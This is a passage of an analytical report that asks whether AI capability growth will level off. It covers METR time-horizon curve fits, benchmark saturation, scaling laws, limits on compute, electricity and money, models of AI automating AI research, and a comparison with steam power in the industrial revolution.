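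A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit puts around 6 June 2025. The best models then had time horizons of about 100 minutes on the original suite. OpenAI's o3 had reached 94 minutes in April, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 109 in July. The fitted ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes. If the fit were right, GPT-5.1 Codex Max would already have been most of the way there.

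Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as Codex Max but isn't among the 15 models, scored 289 minutes on the same suite, about 45% above the ceiling. This counts against the curve but doesn't refute it, because the score's confidence interval starts at 110 minutes, which is below the ceiling.

Scores on the revised suite are harder to compare with the ceiling. GPT-5's 214 minutes appears to exceed it too, but the same model scored 138 minutes on the original tasks. That 55% increase was the largest in METR's comparison, so raising the ceiling by the same proportion favors the fit. The adjusted ceiling is about 310 minutes, and Opus 4.5's revised score of 320 is barely above it.

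The next generation of models exceeded even the raised ceiling. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at 4 hours. A model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon. With a β of 1 it is four times as long, which would be 16 hours. That is about three times the raised ceiling, though at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the same criticism with a chart on which the first model released after the analysis misses the Pennsylvania team's curve.

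The two-part model is harder to dismiss on this evidence. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so results from AI models released in early 2026 could not show which forecast was right. Both forecasts seem to have been too low. Starting from Codex Max's 173 minutes and doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have reached only about four and a half hours by the end of March 2026. The continued exponential growth that METR reported in November counts against a plateau from July, but a few months is too short a period for a strong test.

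### Why the inflection point depends on the scale

The date of an inflection point depends on the units of measurement, even if the curve fits the data perfectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an example. Epoch AI computes it by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

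ECI scores have risen roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon has grown exponentially over the same years. The two trends are consistent. Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a rise of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or about every four months.

An inflection point can therefore appear on one chart but not the other. Suppose the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year and slows to 10. The index would suggest that progress has passed its inflection point. But by the rule of thumb, the horizon's annual growth has slowed from eightfold to fourfold. If the horizon went from 1 hour to 8 hours in the last fast year, it goes from 8 to 32 hours in the first slow one. The annual gain rises from 7 hours to 24, so the curve in hours is still getting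 steeper.

A logarithmic scale of task length treats every doubling as equally hard, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time humans need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore get from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the revised suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes, so models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. This may explain some of the fast growth in METR's trend since 2024.

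Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can solve the problem. He says one needs a scale on which each additional unit always means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature, to say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better.

Lewis's objection applies to METR's exponential as much as to the logistic curve, but some claims about a plateau are still meaningful. Changing the scale can create or remove an inflection point, but if the best models stopped improving, their time horizon in minutes, its logarithm and the ECI would all go flat together. Several uncapped measures flattening at the same time would therefore suggest that progress had ended. By late 2026, neither the ECI nor the time horizon had flattened.

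### Epoch's test for acceleration

Unlike the Pennsylvania paper, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested its curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

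To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the results up to an early cutoff (January 2024 for METR's horizons) and measured how well it predicted the models of the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, until the data ran out. A curve that follows past data closely but forecasts badly does poorly on this test. Epoch also checked that its conclusions held for four ways of choosing which models to include.

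On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact growth rate. It also warns that reasoning arrived with other changes, such as more computation when a model answers and more reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.

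WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in pace. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers.

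The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it was not designed to find a plateau. None of the eight curves is an S-curve. Epoch constrained five so that they can only keep a steady pace or accelerate, and the sixth, a single straight line, cannot change pace. The other two, the pair of lines and a line with one break, could have shown slower growth in recent years but didn't, so no slowdown large enough to dominate the results had happened by April 2026.

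Epoch's result is compatible with the idea behind the two-part model, since Ge and colleagues also think that reasoning caused a burst of fast progress. They expect the burst to end, whereas extending Epoch's faster line assumes that it will continue. The outcome depends on whether developers can keep improving reasoning or find something to follow it, which in turn depends on the limits on compute, money and ideas.

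### Why scores out of 100 always flatten

Many of the charts that people cite as evidence of a plateau show scores on a single benchmark. Like the test scores that Mollick extrapolated, such a score has to flatten as it nears 100%, even if the models keep improving. Epoch's method for combining mathematics benchmarks shows why the result is an S-curve. Epoch AI models the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly as

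p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability rises at a constant rate, this is the logistic function from the start of the report, with a ceiling of 100%.

Suppose a is 1 and a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, so it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Two more units of ability raise this to 88%, a gain of 38 points. The next two raise it to 98%, a gain of 10. The model improved equally both times, so the flattening is entirely due to the test. Including questions of many difficulties stretches out a benchmark's S-curve, but scores still can't exceed 100%.

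A benchmark has saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which has since been retitled, noted that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster. MMLU, a test with questions from many academic subjects, has saturated, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In early 2025, MMLU's lead author helped create a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model at its release scored 13.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. Scores rise fastest in this range and flatten near the maximum, so these gains are weak evidence of an explosion in ability, and the later flattening will be equally weak evidence of a plateau.

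A test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning neared saturation especially fast. *Think Fast*, which introduced the test, used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models' time horizon on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, nearly saturated the tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Scores on the test will now barely rise, even though the model beat the 2028 forecast about two years early.

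### Faster on the index, far behind at work

Progress may have accelerated further recently. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and found that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimates overall that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

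According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine most of the basis for the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

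The fit also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks only a steeper slope fits once the company's unreleased models are included. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. One company can speed up this way while the frontier keeps its old pace, and the ECI's 14 to 16 points a year show no doubling for the industry as a whole.

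AI models look much less capable when they are measured on real work. Naam calculates that models at Google and OpenAI complete 80% of research tasks that would take a person around 9 and 16 minutes respectively. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times as high. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two highest-scoring models on the ECI. METR found a similar weakness in judgment in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

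These results show that benchmark horizons overstate what models can do at work, but performance at work can be low and still be rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these rates into METR's formula, and treating the tasks as 3 and 6 hours long, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark.

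The calculation is rough, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved. Naam uses the 80% horizon instead and finds much slower growth between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The two results can differ because an agent may start to complete some long tasks while still failing many short ones. Neither calculation can locate a bend in the curve, because two dates give only one growth rate.

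## Limits on compute, money and ideas, and the effect of AI doing AI research

Capability data alone can't show where the curve bends, so forecasters also study what drives AI progress. Developers make models more capable by training them with more compute and by finding better methods. Shortages of electricity, chips, data or money could slow the growth of compute, and better methods could become harder to find. AI systems that do AI research could instead speed up progress.

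### Why equal gains need multiplied inputs

A language model learns by predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that its prediction error falls as a power of the training compute:

E = a × C^(−b)

Here E is the error, C is the compute, and a and b are constants. In their experiments b was about 0.05, so halving the error takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses this figure in *The Scaling Paradox* to argue that scaling is a remarkably inefficient way to reduce error.

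*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) divides a language model's error into a part that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and a part that can be reduced. In its formula, the reducible part falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, if the developer strikes the right balance between model size and the amount of training text. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

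Under either formula, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the removable error, and the next tenfold increase removes about 30% of the removable error that remains. If the first increase raises the cost of a training run from $10 million to $100 million, the second raises it to $1 billion and the third to $10 billion.

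Prediction error measures capability only indirectly, and nobody has a reliable formula for converting one into the other. But the broad pattern seems to hold for capability too, since the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line while developers multiplied their compute every year. If steady progress depends on exponential growth in inputs, it should slow when that growth slows, even if the inputs keep growing.

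### How fast the inputs have grown

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. Compute grew faster than spending because chips improved and developers ran them for longer.

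Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute, is harder to measure. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by the gain from better methods, would then have grown by 7 to 26 times a year.

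These estimates use data from before developers began training models to reason, and they treat better methods as separate from more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the two are hard to separate. The largest gain it identified came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer saves far more compute in large models than in small ones, so some of the apparent progress in methods occurred only because developers were also building bigger models.

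### Electricity, chips and data

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. The table gives its central estimates as multiples of GPT-4's training compute. The last column is based on training compute growing fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 | Date at which growth of 4x a year reaches it |
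|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10,000 × GPT-4 | End of 2029 |
| Chips | 45,000 × GPT-4 | End of 2030 |
| Data | 100,000 × GPT-4 | Mid-2031 |

Epoch's ranges around these estimates are very wide, but the dates vary less than the limits. If the electricity limit were ten times higher, developers would reach it only 20 months later with growth of 4 times a year. With growth of 5 times a year, they would reach the original limit about a year sooner.

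**Electricity.** A frontier training run keeps a huge number of chips busy for months. Epoch expected that by 2030 a single site could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a network of sites 2 to 45. A large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt. In 2025 Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, so developers would probably have to spread a run over several sites. Epoch has since become less worried about power. *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) argues that electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, so developers can afford to pay well above the usual price for gas turbines, or for solar panels and batteries, if the grid can't connect them in time.

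AI chips need a special kind of fast memory and a packaging process that joins it to the processor, and few companies can supply either. Epoch estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could supply one training run with the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, with a possible range of 20 million to 400 million. New factories take years to build, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would lose a lot of money if it built them and the demand didn't come.

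**Data.** *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text, and expected developers to have used it all by sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch's limit is higher because it also counts images, video and model-written text. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage further, because the model learns from its own attempts, which a program marks.

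Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warn that progress in fields where a program can check the answers might not transfer to messy real-world tasks. A 2026 Korea Times column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, gives cancer research as an example of a field where results arrive too slowly to correct a model's errors. A shortage of good data could therefore make progress level off in medicine or management while it continues quickly in programming and mathematics.

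None of these limits seems to have been close in late 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of new methods would seriously hold the company back in the next 12 months, Infobae reports. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this finding.

### Money and the cost of running models

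Money may run short before any physical input does. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to make about $760 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to The Korea Times. In 2024 the same four were spending on AI at an annual rate of about $230 billion. The two figures may not count the same things, but together they suggest growth of about 1.8 times a year. At that pace the four would spend more than $4 trillion in 2029, or roughly 15% of current annual US GDP.

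Spending on that scale is possible. Epoch argued in a 2024 study that investors could rationally pay for enormous training runs if they expected AI to automate a large share of the world's work. But they would need to see revenue growing almost as fast as spending, and nobody can be sure that it will. Even if it did, spending couldn't keep growing by 1.8 times a year for much longer, because at that rate it would exceed the output of the American economy around 2033.

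Developers also need chips to run their models. Models usually do better when they reason for longer before answering, but each use then costs more. The Decoder reports that METR has introduced a measure of the point at which AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, become more expensive than people. If agents' costs rise rapidly as tasks get longer, their time horizons overstate how much useful work companies can afford to give them.

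Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, and his argument combines these points. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that much of the progress since late 2024 came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. Expanding reinforcement learning at first added little to total training compute because it started as a tiny part of training. If it takes 1% of a developer's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. He also finds that reinforcement learning gives poor returns: using a hundred times as much compute for it improves a model about as much as letting the model reason for ten times as long.

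The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* similarly forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. By October 2026 there was no sign of this slowdown at Anthropic, whose models were improving faster than before. Ord's date has not arrived yet. His argument is a strong reason to expect one source of fast progress to run out, but researchers could still find another, as they did when reasoning models took over from simple scaling.

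### A bend without a ceiling

If spending stops growing, compute will keep growing because better chips let the same budget buy more of it each year. If the amount a fixed budget buys doubled roughly every two years, in line with the long-run record of computer hardware, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

Suppose that compute now grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth falls to 1.4-fold and methods keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 4.2-fold. Under a scaling law, each doubling of effective compute adds about the same amount of capability, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of the annual growth factor. The logarithm of 4.2 is 53% of the logarithm of 15, so progress continues at about half its former pace, even though the growth factor is less than a third of what it was.

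Progress slows much more if better methods also depend on compute. Researchers must train models to test their ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some ideas help only at large scale. In the extreme case, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, to about 1.26 times a year.

| Compute, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Pace | Years to multiply effective compute by 1,000 |
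|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 100% | 2.6 |
| 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | 53% | 4.8 |
| 1.4x | 1.26x | 1.8x | 21% | 12.2 |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, defend a position close to the bottom row. They point out that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They derive that if the experiments that produce better methods also need compute, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to compute's. Under OpenAI's own projections of its compute, models would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Their model assumes that AI research doesn't speed itself up, so the delay is only as likely as that assumption.

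In all three rows, the curve keeps rising as long as chips or methods improve. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to such data would see a bend and infer a ceiling that didn't exist. This matters to people who oppose a deliberate slowdown because they expect progress to flatten by itself. At half the present pace, models would still reach any given level of capability, only later.

### When research feeds on itself

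Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into progress. Applied to AI methods, it can be written as

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is how good the methods are, R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and is usually less than 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

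With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises, and keeping it steady requires hiring more people. If AI systems instead do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each improvement in methods lets those chips do more research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on r = λ/β.

If r is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, so progress accelerates even without new chips. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, methods improve 58% faster once they are ten times better. If r is less than 1, progress slows down. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, methods improve half as fast once they are ten times better. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the condition in terms of generations of AI agents. For progress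 to accelerate without human help, each generation must improve its successor by more than its predecessor improved it.

Progress can accelerate even when ideas are getting harder to find, if a technology can do its own research. Computer chips are the usual example of this difficulty. The Korea Times cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But that increase is only about four doublings of research effort, while density doubled about twenty times over the four decades the study covers. That puts r, the number of times density doubles for each doubling of research effort, at around 5. If the chips had been able to do all of the research themselves, their progress would have accelerated, at least until something other than research limited it.

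Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho of Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). Their estimate was around 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which had the best data, and above 1 in some other areas. The uncertainty was too large to tell whether r is above or below 1 for AI research.

Automation could cause a large burst of progress even if r is below 1. Suppose that methods have been improving threefold a year and that automating the research suddenly multiplies the effort by ten, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1. The first year would then bring about as much progress as three years at the old pace, the second about as much as a year and a half, and the third about as much as one year. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, an unsigned blog post, reports a similar result from a more detailed model, with 3.5 years of progress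 in the first year after full automation when r is 0.7. Such a burst could overwhelm safety work even though it would soon fade.

People often call both possibilities recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) avoid using the phrase as a technical term because some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to a runaway process. People who agree that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore still have very different expectations of what happens next.

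### Experiments that can't be hurried

The simple model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects automated researchers to do about 50 times as much work a week as human ones, because they work ten times faster and never stop (quoted in Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). But a training run takes as long for an AI researcher as for a human one. If 60% of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments and 40% to thinking and coding, doing the thinking and coding 50 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.6 times faster.

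Better researchers could reduce the waiting by choosing their experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well researchers' work can replace compute, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, work could substitute for compute, but in a model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. We can't yet tell from the data whether Patel's 50-fold speed-up would still be possible if researchers had to wait for chips.

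In reply, Patel compares AI research that doesn't need huge experiments to mathematics, where AI has gone in three years from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem, according to OpenAI. He argues that progress in both fields comes from great persistence and connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, and that researchers in both can check the results. He therefore expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers as suddenly as it overtook mathematicians.

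One experiment gives this some support. Anthropic set its models an open problem in AI safety that required them to propose and test hypotheses. Fist and Khan report that the models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. The result is Anthropic's own and covers a single problem with a clear score. Cunningham suggests that such problems are the easy part of AI research. Agents should do well at improving the prompts and software around a model, since they can test many ideas cheaply. The first and largest stage of training is much harder to improve, because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a long time and a lot of money.

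### Evidence that the feedback is weak

Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop from better AI to better AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks AI will eventually do research autonomously, but that diminishing returns will prevent runaway progress unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. His estimate depends on parameters that nobody has measured well, and he says he could be wrong.

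His account of how much research AI can do alone is better supported. In OpenAI's internal data, its models, working without human help, completed 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes. A chart from Anthropic showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks, but completing none of them autonomously. Both companies were reporting on themselves and had more reason to exaggerate their models' abilities than to hide them.

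Large numbers of agents may not make up for this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with agents working in parallel. He finds that they finish easy work much faster, but that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. In the growth model this means a low λ. If λ were 0.2, a thousand times as many agents would speed up progress only fourfold. But Naam admits that the experiments are few and don't show whether large groups of agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs.

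The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Smith's summary, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes a runaway process less likely. Rising costs are good evidence of diminishing returns. But r can still be well above 1 when returns diminish, as it was for chips, so how much they diminish matters more than whether they do.

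Whitfill and Cunningham are more cautious than any of them. In a paper with seven other economists, they list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or of compute for experiments, and AI skills that are useful for only some parts of research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates of the parameters very loose. The most uncertain parameter is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and the whole dispute depends on it.

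### What the laboratories' own figures show

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how AI speeds up its work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the code its models wrote in late 2025 was somewhat worse than human code, according to The Decoder.

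Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that eight times as much code implies a large increase in research, though not necessarily an eightfold one. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tries puts the increase in a researcher's output above twofold. As a simple illustration, if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles it. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him, and his assumption about quality is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remarks.

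Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. The Indian Express reports that by October, informal polls on Slack put the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold. People are bad at estimating these gains. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

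METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but some programmers avoided tasks that they would have to do without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Their reluctance suggests that they found AI useful. But METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a bad guide to the real effect, so there is no good experimental measurement of how much current models speed up skilled programmers, let alone AI researchers.

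### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's report of November 2026 is the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up the overall pace of progress. It found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in compute could also have caused this, but METR says it can confidently rule that out because training compute did not start growing faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal when the acceleration began in late 2025.

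The investigators had unusually good access. According to METR's account, which Zvi quotes, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and the amount the company spent on running agents, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models. METR's findings contradicted what people close to the subject had expected. Its own team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

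METR compared Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August 2026, with the private version and concluded that the public one understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The outside investigators gave a higher estimate than the company had given publicly, even though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had reasons to impress investors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to measure the speedup exactly. He defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

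In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson mentions other explanations for a doubling: a one-time jump, training aimed too closely at the tests, and a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning. With such a shift, total training compute could keep growing at its old rate while the part that most improves test scores grew much faster. This would also fit Ord's forecast, since the shift can happen only once. METR saw how Anthropic divided its compute and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

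METR's result measures how much AI is speeding up research at one company now. Even if METR is right about the cause, that doesn't show that r is greater than 1. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each new generation of models would have to keep adding to that speed while ideas became harder to find. So far AI has helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration, and some signs that AI's autonomous work will soon matter more.

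Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated differ by about five years. A simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. According to Zvi, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's internal ratings of Claude's role in research and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The difference matters because money and electricity limit how long compute can keep growing quickly. In 2027, automated researchers could still be getting several times more compute for their experiments every year. Spending is very unlikely to have kept growing at its present rate until 2032, so by then they would probably have to make progress with a chip supply that was growing much more slowly.

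## The industrial revolution comparison and the adoption of AI

The argument's second premise is that AI is comparable to the technologies of the industrial revolution. People who say this usually mean that AI will cause an upheaval on the scale of the first industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the late 18th century with steam engines and mechanised cotton mills. Some call this upheaval a second industrial revolution, but historians already use that name for the period from roughly 1870 to 1914, when electricity, cheap steel and industrial chemicals spread through Europe and North America.

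Economic historians have found that steam and electricity each took decades to raise output. Comparing AI to the industrial revolution therefore suggests a slower change than most people who make the comparison seem to expect.

### Whether AI is a general-purpose technology

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995) gives the standard definition of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes innovation more productive in the industries that use it. Electric motors made innovation more productive by letting manufacturers design better factories, which was worth much more than the savings on energy.

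AI already has the required spread across industries, at least in a shallow sense. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail were using AI in spring 2026. Steam power was much more concentrated. According to Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), mining and cotton textiles still had almost half of Britain's steam power in 1870, a century after James Watt patented his improved engine, and farms hardly used it.

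AI also keeps improving, as its growing time horizons and falling prices show. The evidence is weakest that it spurs innovation in other industries. OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere on personalised advice about pesticides, but one project doesn't show that farming is innovating faster. METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic is stronger evidence, but it concerns the AI industry. AI is probably a general-purpose technology, though there isn't yet proof that it meets this last criterion.

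The label "general purpose technology" is also less informative than it seems. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, note that economists have applied it to lasers, the internet, the factory system and many other things, and worry that the concept is getting out of hand. The definition also doesn't imply that people can't stop or delay a technology that meets it.

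### Steam's late contribution

Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. His estimate included the effects of having more engines and railways per worker and of the falling cost of the power and transport they supplied.

| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
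| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

In the four decades to 1800, steam raised output per worker by only about 0.4% in total. Its contribution peaked about 80 years after Watt's 1769 patent according to the working paper, or about 100 years after it according to the published version, Crafts (2004). Most accounts of the industrial revolution end before either date. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories gaining from being closer together, but Crafts argues that these were negligible before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards. Including them would therefore strengthen his conclusion that steam's contribution came late.

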